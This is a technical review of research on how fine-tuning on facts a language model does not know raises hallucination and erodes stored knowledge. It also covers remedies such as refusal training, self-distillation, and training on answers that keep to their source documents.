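The first test of the idea used Llama 2 7B and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In one training set, the answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the other, this was true only for familiar questions, and the answers to unfamiliar ones were split evenly between B and C. Both models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model spread its probability over all four letters, while the second moved toward giving B and C half each.

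A second experiment compared three models trained on TriviaQA, a collection of short trivia questions. The first was trained on the correct answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained with "I don't know" in place of the answers to unfamiliar questions, and it gave that reply more often the less familiar a question was. The third was trained on just as many "I don't know" replies, but to randomly chosen questions, and it refused familiar and unfamiliar questions at about the same rate. So a model learns to refuse the questions it can't answer only if the refusals in its training data are for questions of that kind.

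Gekhman and colleagues tried the same replacement on their half-unknown training set. The model then answered only 58.7% of the questions, but the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from 43.0% to 61.8%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%, while correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%. The accuracy of the model's answers also stopped falling with longer training.

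If a model knows nothing about a subject, it should learn roughly the same way of guessing from an invented answer as from a true one of the same kind. The form of an answer matters mainly on questions the model can't answer, where confident replies train it to guess and admissions of ignorance train it to hold back.

Schulman thought that reinforcement learning could teach a model when to hold back an answer, because the model gets feedback on its own answers. Kang and colleagues tested this by giving 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when "I don't know" also earned −3, but mostly declined to answer them when it earned 0. If *p* is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*). This is above zero only when *p* is more than 60%, so under the second scoring rule the model should answer only if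 it is more than 60% sure.

Long answers need a more complicated version of this method. Kang and colleagues trained two reward models from Llama 2 7B to estimate how factual a text is. One was trained on texts by the stronger GPT-3.5 and the other on texts by Llama 2 itself, with ratings from FActScore in both cases. GPT-3.5's texts contained many true claims that Llama 2 couldn't have recognized as true, so a reward model trained on them might learn to rate unfamiliar claims as true in general. That model overrated texts on unfamiliar subjects by a wide margin, and the other didn't.

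This affected the models that Kang and colleagues then trained with these rewards. After ordinary instruction tuning, 47% of the claims in a model's biographies and 45% of those in its plot summaries were true. Reinforcement learning raised these figures to 53% and 54% with the reward model based on GPT-3.5's texts, and to 64% and 80% with the other reward model. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet show, the instruction-tuned model made up a story about a small yellow dog and a boy named Jimmy. The best model called it a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vague and not quite right but much closer.

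### Answers from a larger teacher

Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, tested Schulman's prediction about teacher models more directly. They had LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B answer the same TriviaQA questions and made a training set from each model's results. Each set kept the correct answers to questions the model got right and used "I don't know" as the answer to those it got wrong. They then trained LLaMA 7B on each set and tested it on 17,524 new questions.

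| Source of training answers | Epochs | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B (the student itself) | 1 | 7,205 | 675 | 9,644 |
| LLaMA 13B | 1 | 8,390 | 1,168 | 7,966 |
| LLaMA 7B (the student itself) | 5 | 6,614 | 426 | 10,484 |
| LLaMA 13B | 5 | 7,475 | 1,134 | 8,915 |

Over the five epochs, the larger model's data led to 125% more wrong answers on average than the student's own data, even though the training data contained only correct answers and refusals. But after five epochs, the student also gave 861 more correct answers than with its own data, along with 708 more wrong ones. Someone who wants as many correct answers as possible might accept this trade, but it would be a bad one in medicine, for example.

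The larger model knew more of the answers, so its training set also contained fewer refusals, and this alone could make the student less cautious. Wee and Baghdadi didn't separate the effect of the number of refusals from the effect of their placement. Kang and colleagues did in their TriviaQA experiment, which suggests that placement matters. The number of wrong answers also varied a lot between epochs (from 1,459 to 2,150 to 1,134 with the larger model's data), so the average increase of 125% is a rough estimate.

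### Mismatch in ordinary instruction data

Trivia questions are far simpler than most instruction data. In *Knowledge Verification to Nip Hallucination in the Bud*, Wan, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for unknown content in about 70,000 varied and often complex requests derived from Alpaca. They used GPT-3.5 to identify the requests that needed factual knowledge and, for each one, to write a short summary of the relevant facts and three multiple-choice questions about them. The base model then answered the questions, and an example counted as a mismatch if the model got two or fewer right.

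Models with more mismatches tended to hallucinate more after tuning. About 30% of the examples were mismatches for Pythia 7B, an older model with a much smaller pretraining corpus. Llama 2 7B had fewer, and Mistral 7B fewer still. On one set of test requests, GPT-4 found hallucinations in 46% of Pythia's answers, 24% of Llama 2's and 22% of Mistral's. On another set, Mistral hallucinated more than Llama 2 (36% against 32%) despite having fewer mismatches.

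The correlation is weak evidence, because a model that knows less would probably hallucinate more whatever its tuning data. Stronger evidence is that removing the mismatched examples lowered the hallucination rate for these three models in all twelve comparisons, by 1 to 10 points, though by less than 4 in ten of them. The largest drop, for Llama 2 on TruthfulQA, amounted to only about nine answers, because GPT-4 judged just a sample of the questions. A fairer comparison would also test the effect of removing the same number of examples at random, in case a smaller dataset itself changes the rate.

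### Long answers and necessary new facts

A major objection is that most of this evidence comes from short factual questions. A model either knows the answer to a trivia question or doesn't, but a long answer usually mixes claims it knows with claims it doesn't. A developer can't replace the whole answer with "I don't know" without losing the known claims, and removing only the unknown ones takes much more work. Gekhman and colleagues say their advice to filter out unknown examples still needs testing on long answers. Kang and colleagues partly address this objection by testing biographies and plot summaries, as do Wan and colleagues by testing varied requests, but both studies used an automatic judge to decide what was true.

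The studies also differ in the amount of training. Gekhman and colleagues trained for 50 epochs and saw little harm in the first few, whereas Wan and colleagues trained for three, which is closer to normal practice. A fact that appears once in a large dataset may not be repeated enough to do this kind of damage. But training for only a few epochs isn't a reliable safeguard. Kaplan and colleagues saw a milder version of the damage with Alpaca data, and Wee and Baghdadi's student model gave many more wrong answers after a single epoch. When the data mixes many tasks, there may also be no single stopping point that is best for all of them.

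Another objection is that developers sometimes have to teach a model new facts, for example about a company's products or recent events. They couldn't do this if the data excluded all answers beyond the model's knowledge. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, advises against fine-tuning for this purpose. He recommends putting the facts in the prompt instead, which he compares to taking an exam with open notes. This works well if the developer can identify the facts relevant to a request and they fit in the prompt.

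Fine-tuning can teach facts too, as Raghavendra and colleagues showed with their 100 news events. It is difficult to do this without harming the rest of the model's knowledge, but Kaplan and colleagues report a training method that largely avoids such harm. An unknown answer may therefore be worth keeping if the developer wants the model to learn the fact and trains it in a way that protects its other knowledge. Most unknown claims in ordinary instruction data don't meet this condition, since the person or model writing the answer just happened to include them.

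## Why learning new facts damages old ones

The loss of old knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues measured has three main explanations. The first is that the model learns the habit Schulman described, of answering whether or not it can recall the fact. If so, unknown facts should do about the same damage whatever they are about. The second is limited capacity, meaning that the model's parameters can hold only so many facts, so new ones replace old ones. The damage should then grow with the number of new facts and affect all the old ones alike. The third is interference, meaning that the model stores facts about similar subjects in overlapping ways, so storing a new fact also alters old ones. The damage should then depend on how similar the new subjects are to the old.

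### Training with and without unknown facts

Kaplan and colleagues tested these explanations against one another, mostly on the base model Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They took 8,000 facts that the model recalled with every prompt and 8,000 that it never recalled. The facts were of four kinds: the country a place is in, capitals, the language of creative works, and the country of origin of creative works. The test questions were about other facts of the same kinds, which the model had all recalled reliably before training.

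In the first epoch or two, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93%. As it learned the unknown facts, accuracy fell by about 15 points, to 78%, and leveled off once the model had learned them. A model trained only on known facts stayed at about 96%. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern, ending 11 to 12 points below versions trained only on known facts.

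Accuracy fell more on facts that the base model recalled with some prompts but not others, from about 64% to 43% in the small model. Training on known facts alone also reduced accuracy on facts that the base model almost never ranked first, from about 16% to 5%, while training on a mixture of known and unknown facts left it at 14%. Perhaps training on easy facts alone makes a model worse at retrieving difficult ones.

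These results show that the unknown facts cause the drop, but all three explanations predict that.

### Made-up place names

To separate the explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each one a real country at random. They made some names by combining parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and used random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee" for the rest. The question was always which country the place is in. The number of new places ranged from 1,000 to a million, and the model learned all the new facts in every case.

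Learning a million name-like places lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points. Learning places with identifiers for names lowered it by 0 to 4 points, regardless of how many places there were. The researchers also made two intermediate sets by replacing one or two tokens of each recombined name with tokens from identifiers. The table shows the effect of learning 10,000 places from each set. Similarity is the cosine between the base model's representations of the new names and of real cities, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

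| New names | Similarity to real cities | Drop in accuracy on real places (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Recombined, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Recombined, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Recombined | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Limited capacity can't explain this, since both kinds of name came with the same number of facts. The amount of information in the experiment was also probably far below the model's limit. Picking one of about 200 countries takes fewer than 8 bits, so the answers to a million such questions contain about 8 million bits, or about one bit for every 190 parameters. Ordinary instruction data contain far fewer facts than that.

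Kaplan and colleagues also take the result as evidence against the habit explanation, because the model practiced answering unknown questions just as much with identifiers as with names. This argument is convincing if the habit applies to all questions equally. But a model could also learn to guess only when a subject looks like a place name, as "Bergadena" does and an identifier doesn't. The graded result would fit this narrower habit too.

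Changes inside the model also give some support to interference. The researchers compared its middle-layer representations of real places before and during training. The distance between the two (one minus their cosine) rose to about 0.05 within the first epoch for both kinds of name, then stayed there with identifiers but kept rising to 0.11 with recombined names. The representations of real places also moved relative to one another, which wouldn't obviously happen if training had only changed how readily the model guesses.

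### How one new fact changes an old one

Kaplan and colleagues explain the results with a simple model of memory. Each subject *x* has a key, a vector *k* that represents it inside the network, and each possible answer *y* has a vector *u*. The memory is a matrix that adds up one product for every stored fact:

$$W = \sum_{x} u_{f(x)}\, k_x^\top, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x$$

Here *f(x)* is the stored answer for *x*, and *s* is the score of answer *y* when someone asks about *x*. The model gives the answer with the highest score. If all keys were perpendicular and had length one, multiplying the matrix by Milan's key would remove every term except Milan's and leave the vector for Italy. Real keys overlap, so the result also includes small amounts of the vectors for other answers.

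Now the model trains on a new fact with subject *j* and answer *a*. The slope of the training loss with respect to the score of each answer is that answer's current probability, minus 1 in the case of *a*. Each score depends on the matrix through the answer's vector and the subject's key, so one training step with learning rate η adds

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_a - \bar{u})\,k_j^\top, \qquad \bar{u} = \sum_y p_y u_y$$

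where *p* is the probability the model gives to each answer before the step. To find the effect on an old fact about subject *h*, multiply this change by the old subject's key:

$$\Delta s_y(h) = \underbrace{\eta\, u_y^\top (u_a - \bar{u})}_{\text{answer term}} \;\times\; \underbrace{k_j^\top k_h}_{\text{key overlap}}$$

The answer term sets how strongly a training step pushes the model toward the new answer, and how much of that push affects the old fact depends on the key overlap.

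A two-dimensional example shows how this can make a model forget. Milan's key is (1, 0), and the answer vectors are (1, 0) for Italy and (0, 1) for Greece. If the only stored fact is that Milan is in Italy, Milan scores 1 for Italy and 0 for Greece. The new fact is that Bergadena is in Greece. Bergadena's key is (0.8, 0.6), which overlaps with Milan's by 0.8. Before training, Bergadena therefore scores 0.8 for Italy and 0 for Greece, which gives probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31. Subtracting the average answer vector, weighted by these probabilities, from Greece's vector gives (−0.69, 0.69).

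With a learning rate of 1, the step changes Bergadena's scores to 0.11 for Italy and 0.69 for Greece, so the model has learned the new fact. Milan's scores change by 0.8 times as much, from 1 to 0.45 for Italy and from 0 to 0.55 for Greece. The model now puts Milan in Greece. If the new place had instead been an identifier with the key (0, 1), the overlap would have been zero. The model would still have learned that the place is in Greece, without any change to Milan. (The example exaggerates the contrast, since the real identifiers still had some similarity to cities.)

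For many new facts, the effects partly cancel and partly add up. Kaplan and colleagues estimate the chance of forgetting an old fact as

$$\Pr(\text{forget } h) \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right), \qquad S_h = \sum_j (k_j^\top k_h)^2$$

where *g* is a decreasing function, *m* is the old answer's lead over its closest rival and *d* is the number of dimensions. *S* adds up the squared overlaps, so doubling every overlap has the same effect as quadrupling the number of new facts. This explains why numbers matter a great deal for name-like places and hardly at all for identifiers. It also explains the heavier losses among half-known facts, whose answers have a smaller lead.

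The derivation assumes that the keys stay fixed during training, although measurements show that they move. It also assumes that every new fact has a different answer, whereas the million invented places shared a limited number of countries. The researchers use the formula only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, and it does this well.

### Which facts and tasks suffer

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, studied how the damage spreads between types of fact and types of task. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a major and a university. They used extra pretraining to teach Qwen2.5 1.5B the facts about 2,000 of these people, and kept half of those 2,000 for tests. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model only on questions about known people. For each of four other copies, they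 replaced the questions on one attribute with questions about unknown people.

Accuracy on the replaced attribute fell by more than half, for example from 54.9% to 25.2% for birth years. It fell only slightly on the other three attributes, for which the training data still contained known facts. On real-world questions, accuracy fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%. Larger models were also affected, with Qwen3 8B and Qwen2.5 32B losing about 81% and 74% of their accuracy on the replaced attribute after a single epoch, though with a lower learning rate.

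The damage depended heavily on whether every example of a type of fact was unknown. When Dang and colleagues mixed unknown examples of an attribute with known ones, accuracy fell slowly until the unknown ones dominated. When they removed the known examples, even a few unknown ones did severe damage. The overall share of unknown answers in a dataset can therefore be misleading. A dataset in which 5% of the answers are unknown could do more harm if those answers include all its examples of one kind of question.

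The damage also spread to reasoning tasks, where it depended more on a question's wording than on its meaning. In one task, the model had to say whether a person's birth year was odd. Training on such tasks with unknown people lowered accuracy by 25.6% on the same tasks, by 16.6% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, such as whether the year was even, and by only 6.7% on questions with the same meaning in different words. This fits the memory model if a key represents the whole question and not just the name in it.

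Dang and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier tokens. As accuracy fell, the models paid less attention to the person's name. This would fit the habit explanation, because a model can make the kind of blind guess Kang and colleagues describe without using the name. But blind guessing can't fully explain the damage. After 20 epochs, the model had learned over 95% of the new facts, which it couldn't have done by ignoring names, and accuracy on the replaced attribute was still down by 49%.

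Other evidence suggests that the main damage is outside the attention layers. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that attention patterns changed very little when a model learned about new people, even as its recall of the old ones collapsed. A toy network without attention behaved in much the same way. Kaplan and colleagues found that training only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and are thought to store many facts, did almost exactly as much damage as training the whole model. The loss of attention to names may therefore often be a symptom of the damage. Dang and colleagues did reduce the damage by penalizing changes in the output of the attention layers, but this penalty may also limit changes in the layers that feed into them.

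### Hidden and erased facts

A model may still know a fact that it gets wrong. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts and ended with a small set of known ones, equal to 20% of the data. Its accuracy nearly matched that of a model trained only on known facts, and was much better than when they shuffled the same examples together. Ending with known facts also helped with attributes that those examples didn't cover, which would be hard to explain if training had erased those facts. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, call this kind of loss spurious forgetting and argue that a drop in performance often means the model has lost its adjustment to the task rather than its knowledge.

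In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small model on two groups of fictional people, then trained it on new people whose answers resembled only those of the second group. Recall of the first group collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. Recall then partly recovered, although the first group never appeared in training again, and later declined slowly.

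Their explanation adds to the memory model a component that all keys share. If the new answers are concentrated in one region of the vocabulary, the early training steps all push in the same direction, and the shared component carries that push to every old fact. The old facts keep their positions relative to one another, but the model now favors the new kind of answer. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shared push no longer helps, and the network's normalization (which rescales its internal vectors to a fixed size) causes training to undo it. Smaller changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause the slow, lasting decline. In a pretrained language model, Palit and colleagues restored old facts by removing a single direction from each update.

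The shared push resembles a habit, since it favors a kind of answer whatever the subject, so habit and interference may each explain part of the loss. Kaplan and colleagues found that the type of answer made almost no difference. With a million name-like places, the loss was 38 to 41 points whether the answers were real countries, invented ones or identifiers. But they had spread the answers evenly over the countries, so the shared push would largely have canceled out. Answers in real instruction data are probably spread less evenly. Real names also tend to give hints about the answers, as an Italian surname does about nationality, and in the pretrained model recall recovered by itself only when the names gave no such hints.

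### Two remedies

The first remedy that Kaplan and colleagues tested, self-distillation, lets a model learn new facts while limiting how far its predictions move. They trained the model on known facts for one epoch, froze a copy of it, and continued training on the full mixture with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{\tau^2}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\!\left(p_t^{\text{frozen}} \,\|\, p_t^{\text{current}}\right)$$

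averaged over the examples in a batch. The first term is the ordinary training loss. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the current model's probabilities for the token at position *t* are from the frozen copy's, and is zero when they agree. The weight λ was 1. The temperature τ, which was 0.5, divides the scores before the model turns them into probabilities and so gives more weight to the likeliest tokens.

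The second remedy is to train only the attention layers, for cases where the model doesn't need to learn any new facts.

| Training on half-unknown data | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| LoRA, best setting | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

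Penalizing changes to the parameters helped about as little as LoRA. A possible reason, based on the memory model, is that such penalties restrict all changes equally, whether or not they affect old facts. Self-distillation restricts changes in the answers' scores, where the interference occurs. It worked just as well when limited to the 76 most probable tokens at each position, but did not work with 76 random tokens.

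Training only the attention layers is less reliable than the table suggests. It didn't prevent forgetting in the two larger models, so Kaplan and colleagues had to train only one of the matrices in those layers.

They also tried both remedies on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, training Qwen 2.5 1.5B for five epochs. A larger model identified the examples with factual content and wrote short questions about them. The test used 229 held-out questions that the base model could answer reliably. The AlpacaEval win rates are against reference answers and were measured after four epochs.

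| Training on Alpaca | AlpacaEval | Accuracy on held-out facts after five epochs | Change from start (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% | |
| Standard | 50.5% | 79.5% | −2.6 |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | +3.1 |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% | +4.3 |

The remedies seem to work on ordinary instruction data, but there was little damage to prevent. The loss of 2.6 points under standard training amounts to six questions. After three epochs, the same model had scored 86.9%, the highest score in any run, so a developer who stopped there would have seen no harm. The differences on AlpacaEval are also uncertain, since it used only 200 requests and the untuned model's score varied by two points between runs.

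### False facts and true ones

In the memory model, the answer term depends on how far the new answer is from what the language model already predicts, and the overlap depends on the subject. Nothing in the memory model depends on whether the new fact is true, so an invented date for an obscure battle should do about as much damage as the real one if both are equally unexpected.

By contrast, if the training data make a false claim about a familiar subject, such as putting Milan in Greece, the new key is the same as the old one, so the full update applies to the stored fact. The update is also larger because the model is confident in the old answer. Part of it changes the stored facts about Turin and other similar cities.

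*In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) found that training on contradictions can damage even unrelated knowledge. The researchers taught GPT-2 small, an early language model, 2,000 facts and then 1,000 more, after which it still got about 93% of the first set right. When they then trained it on statements that contradicted the second set, its accuracy on the first set collapsed, falling below 60% even with only 10 to 100 contradictions. GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J showed the same tendency. These models are small and old. With full fine-tuning, they also needed twice as many epochs to learn contradictions as to learn new facts, so some of the damage may come from the extra training. The researchers also trained on contradictions alone, whereas instruction data would mix them with true answers.

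A true fact can also spread where it doesn't belong if it is surprising enough. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) inserted 1,320 short texts, one at a time, while training models on data such as Alpaca. The texts ranged from true statements to scrambled words. After learning a text that associated joy with the color vermilion, a model wrote that polluted water can be vermilion. The less probable the key word was before training, the more it spread to other contexts, and words with a probability above about one in a thousand hardly spread. Three appearances of a text, 20 batches apart, were enough to produce this pattern.

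Sun and colleagues measured the spread as a ratio, so a word could become a hundred times more probable and still be rare. But they showed that surprise was one cause of the spread. They rewrote the texts that had spread the most so that they led up to the key word more gradually. This reduced the spread by a median of 75% in PaLM-2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text.

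A check for truth would thus catch the errors that contradict a model's knowledge, which are probably the most damaging ones.

### Long answers and the habit of guessing

Like Gekhman and colleagues, Kaplan and colleagues measured how a model loses knowledge. They did not measure what a model does when it lacks knowledge, which is what the habit explanation is mainly about. A long answer can require many facts the model lacks. For example, someone who asks for a biography of a little-known chemist expects dates, employers and discoveries, and the model may know none of them.

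When a model is asked about something it never learned, interference can't explain a false answer, because there is no stored fact to damage. Kang and colleagues found that an ordinarily tuned model gave about as much detail on unfamiliar books and films as on familiar ones, but more of it was false. In their trivia experiment, they traced such guessing to the unfamiliar training examples. Becker and colleagues report a similar result for long answers. When they rewrote training answers to keep only the claims that the base model could consistently recall, the tuned models made fewer false claims and became better at refusing on UnknownBench, a test of refusal behavior. Less interference could account for some of the gain in accuracy, but the better refusals suggest that the rewritten answers also changed how readily the models guess.

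Interference probably still matters for long answers about subjects the model partly knows. A biography of a fairly well-known person is mostly half-known details, which were the most easily lost in the experiments with short questions. If a model gets 64% of such details right before training and 43% after, a biography with ten of them would go from about six correct to about four. But a model that writes freely can leave out details it is unsure of, so the real loss depends on whether it has learned to do that.

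Neither remedy teaches the model to say when it doesn't know an answer. A model with only its attention layers trained learns almost none of the unknown answers, but it is still trained to answer every question. Under self-distillation, the extra loss keeps the model close to the frozen copy, which has itself just learned to answer every question. Both methods protect what the model knows but could leave it just as likely to invent facts such as the chemist's employers. Kaplan and colleagues didn't test this, but could have by asking the same models about people who don't exist.

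## Whether answers written from documents make a model more faithful

A model doesn't have to recall facts that are in a document supplied with the request. Many systems therefore search a collection for relevant passages and put them in the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This helps only if the model's answer keeps to the passages. Training on answers written from documents could teach a model to do that, but the effect depends on whether the training examples include the documents too.

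Suppose the guidebook does mention that Dar es Salaam was the capital until 1974, and the training answer repeats the date. With *x* for the request, *d* for the guidebook and *y* for the answer, the loss is one of

$$-\log P_\theta(y \mid x) \qquad \text{or} \qquad -\log P_\theta(y \mid x, d)$$

If the developers leave the guidebook out of the training prompt, as in the FANNO experiment, a student model that never learned the date might give it a probability of 0.01, for a loss of 4.6. Training the student to lower that loss encourages it to state dates without support. With the guidebook in the prompt, the student might already give the date a probability of 0.6, for a loss of 0.5, because base models can copy from text. The easiest way to lower the loss further is then to rely more on the guidebook.

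Keeping the document in the prompt isn't always enough. The answer may include claims that aren't in the document, or the student may already know the facts and learn nothing about using a source.

### Documents that the student never sees

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *DoG-Instruct*, generated training pairs from documents but left the documents themselves out of the pairs. They first trained Llama 2 on about 3,300 examples, made with GPT-4, to turn a text into a request and an answer. They then gave the trained model 20,000 texts, mostly written by people, including Wikipedia articles, court opinions and wikiHow guides. The model selected the useful parts and rewrote them in the neutral tone of an assistant. A filter removed pairs that had too few words in common with the source text, leaving 12,426 pairs. The remaining answers stayed very close to their sources, with 94 to 98%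 of their distinct tokens also appearing in the source text.

Annotators using a search engine checked 50 examples from each of several datasets. They found factual errors in 6 of the DoG-Instruct answers (12%), compared with 11 of GPT-4's answers to the Alpaca requests (22%) and 9 of the answers in Evol-Instruct (18%), which a model also wrote from memory. With so few examples, the differences could easily be chance.

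Llama 2 7B trained on DoG-Instruct beat text-davinci-003 in 53.1% of AlpacaEval comparisons, against 48.3% after training on Evol-Instruct. This seems to conflict with the FANNO experiment, where documents lowered the scores. But DoG-Instruct and Evol-Instruct differ in their requests too, and the DoG-Instruct model's answers were 1.7 times as long, which judges tend to like. When the word-overlap filter was left out, the DoG-Instruct model won only 32.0% of comparisons. Answers that strayed from their source were apparently worse training material, though some of them may just have been garbled.

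Chen and colleagues did not measure whether the trained model's claims were true, or whether it kept to a document when given one. More accurate training answers don't guarantee either. Over 5,000 of the training pairs come from Wikipedia articles that the model wasn't shown, so it may have learned to write encyclopedic detail from memory. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* found that training on Wikipedia text usually led to less accurate models than training on a model's own text, which is some reason to worry about this.

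### ClimateGPT and its incomplete passages

Thulke, Kemmler and colleagues (2025), in *Listen to the Context*, studied ClimateGPT, a version of Llama 2 for questions about climate change. Some of its instruction-tuning prompts included source passages. For each of 334 open-ended test requests, a search system supplied five short passages. GPT-4o then split the answers into claims and checked each claim against the passages.

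The passages given to the 7-billion-parameter ClimateGPT supported only 30% of the claims in its answers. They supported 25% when the model answered without seeing them, so it was hardly using them. For Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had tuned from the same base model, the figure was 48%.

To find the cause, Thulke and colleagues ran the same check on the climate-related training answers. In closed-ended examples, such as summaries, the request contains the text to work on.

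| Part of the training data | Examples | Claims that the supplied text supports |
|---|---|---|
| Senior experts, with passages | 74 | 93% |
| Experts, with passages | 403 | 52% |
| Non-experts, closed-ended | 1,160 | 90% |
| Non-experts, closed-ended, with extra passages | 1,024 | 91% |
| Non-experts, open-ended, with passages | 2,368 | 43% |
| Non-experts, open-ended, no passages | 8,503 | not applicable |

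The 43% is explained by how sources were recorded and added to the prompts. The non-experts had recorded only the web addresses of their sources. ClimateGPT's developers later downloaded some of these pages and used a simple rule to pick the one chunk of text that seemed most relevant to each answer, so the prompt lacked anything else the writer had used. The experts had attached passages, but only for their most important claims.

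Thulke and colleagues then repeated the instruction tuning without some of these subsets, removing each one whole rather than filtering individual examples. Every run kept about 65,000 other examples, mostly on general subjects.

| Non-expert data included | Supported claims in the model's answers |
|---|---|
| All | 30% |
| All except examples with added passages | 57% |
| Only open-ended, no passages | 49% |
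| Only closed-ended, no added passages | 58% |
| None | 53% |

Removing about 3,300 examples, or 4% of the data, produced a model called ClimateGPT Faithful+ and nearly doubled the share of supported claims. Closed-ended examples added 5 to 8 points, even though their text was in the request rather than in the part of the prompt reserved for search results.

These runs also allow a rough comparison between missing and incomplete documents. Including the open-ended answers without passages, which also came from web pages, lowered the score by only 1 to 4 points, while including the examples with added passages lowered it by 27. That makes sense, since an example without a document can't show a model how to treat one. An example whose document lacks most of the answer trains the model to write from memory even when it has a source.

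The experiment doesn't prove that the unsupported claims caused all the damage. The removed data included the 1,024 closed-ended examples, whose answers were 91% supported. To prepare the model for poor search results, the developers had also added up to four irrelevant passages to each example, which may have taught it to ignore passages in general. Training on the same examples with complete sources and the same irrelevant passages would have separated the two possible causes.

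The gain carried over to other tests. On 1,013 questions about climate policy documents, the share of supported claims rose from 44% to 58%. Another metric, LettuceDetect, uses a small classifier to mark unsupported words. By this measure, the share of answers with no unsupported words rose from 6% to 34%, though the newer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reached 65%.

Thulke and colleagues compared the main metric with expert labels for the policy questions, counting an answer as faithful if the metric found support for more than half of its claims. The metric agreed with the experts on 93.7% of the answers they considered faithful but on only 29.5% of those they considered unfaithful. On another dataset, it was too strict and recognized only 20.6% of the supported claims. The labels for the policy questions are noisy, and some of the metric's errors should affect both models alike, so the improvement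 is more trustworthy than the models' scores.

Without documents in the prompt, Faithful+ was no more factual than the original model. Thulke and colleagues found support in their whole collection of 756 climate documents for 57% of its claims, compared with 59% for the original. With passages in the prompt, the figures were 69% and 61%. The change in training data therefore improved the model's use of sources but left its own knowledge about the same.

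### Patient summaries

A cleaner experiment would keep the same documents and answers and remove only the unsupported claims. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, using instructions that doctors at a Boston hospital had written for patients going home. The source document was the section of the medical record that describes the hospital stay.

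Two advanced medical students compared 100 of these summaries with the records and marked 286 unsupported or wrong statements. Most were probably true, since the doctors knew their patients and had access to the rest of the record, and only 15 contradicted the source. The problem is the same as with a missing document, except that only part of what the writer knew is missing.

Hegselmann and colleagues removed or replaced the marked statements by hand. They trained one copy of Llama 2 70B on the 100 original summaries and another on the cleaned ones, then had each write summaries for the same 20 new patients. Training on the cleaned summaries reduced the number of unsupported or wrong statements from 2.60 to 1.55 per summary. The resulting summaries were about as long and left out no more of the key facts (3.73 on average, against 3.77). They used somewhat more medical jargon.

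In a published example, the model trained on the original summaries generated an instruction for a patient to increase a diabetes drug to 1,000 mg twice a day. The patient's record mentioned the drug but not the increase. The model trained on cleaned summaries didn't make this mistake, but both models generated instructions to continue taking antibiotics at home, which the record didn't support either.

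The test covered only twenty patients, and the counts varied so much between summaries that the difference is only about 1.5 standard errors if the two sets are treated as independent. The students also disagreed often. Before discussion, both had marked only about half of the statements in the doctors' summaries. Still, the result fits the one for ClimateGPT, and neither length nor a loss of content can explain it. GPT-4 benefited less. It made 0.70 such statements per summary with five original summaries in its prompt as examples, 0.40 with five cleaned ones, and 0.45 with no examples.

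Cleaning by hand took a lot of work, and GPT-4 couldn't replace it. GPT-4 found only about a fifth of the statements that the students had marked, and the students had accepted most of the text it flagged.

### The conflict with ordinary instruction data

Developers rarely want a model that only works from documents. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether training for general requests and training for faithfulness interfere with each other. They first trained LLaMA-7B to answer questions and write summaries from passages in the prompt, then trained it further on ordinary instruction data with all examples that included a document removed.

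The model's score for following instructions, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 0.30 to 0.74, but its faithfulness on summaries and full-sentence answers fell from 0.82 to 0.55. A separate language model measured faithfulness by estimating whether the passages implied each sentence. The prompts told the model not to add information beyond the passages, so it followed this instruction less well even as it improved at following instructions overall. Longer answers explain part of the drop, but faithfulness also fell substantially among answers no longer than the reference.

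The reverse experiment started with Vicuna-7B, a LLaMA model already tuned on conversations. Training it on document tasks made it much more faithful but lowered its instruction-following score by 37.9%. Changes in answer length again accounted for part of the drop. On a sample of Alpaca requests, the score fell by 36.8% overall, but by 22.0% among answers that stayed about as long as before.

Mixing both kinds of data resolved most of the conflict. To improve on this, Wu and colleagues developed a method called RESET, which uses rejection sampling: the model writes several answers to each request, and only the best one goes into the next round of training. For every request, they sampled at least seven answers from the model trained on the mixture, varying the randomness, and ranked them by

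$$\text{score} = s_{\text{task}} + 2\,s_{\text{quality}}$$

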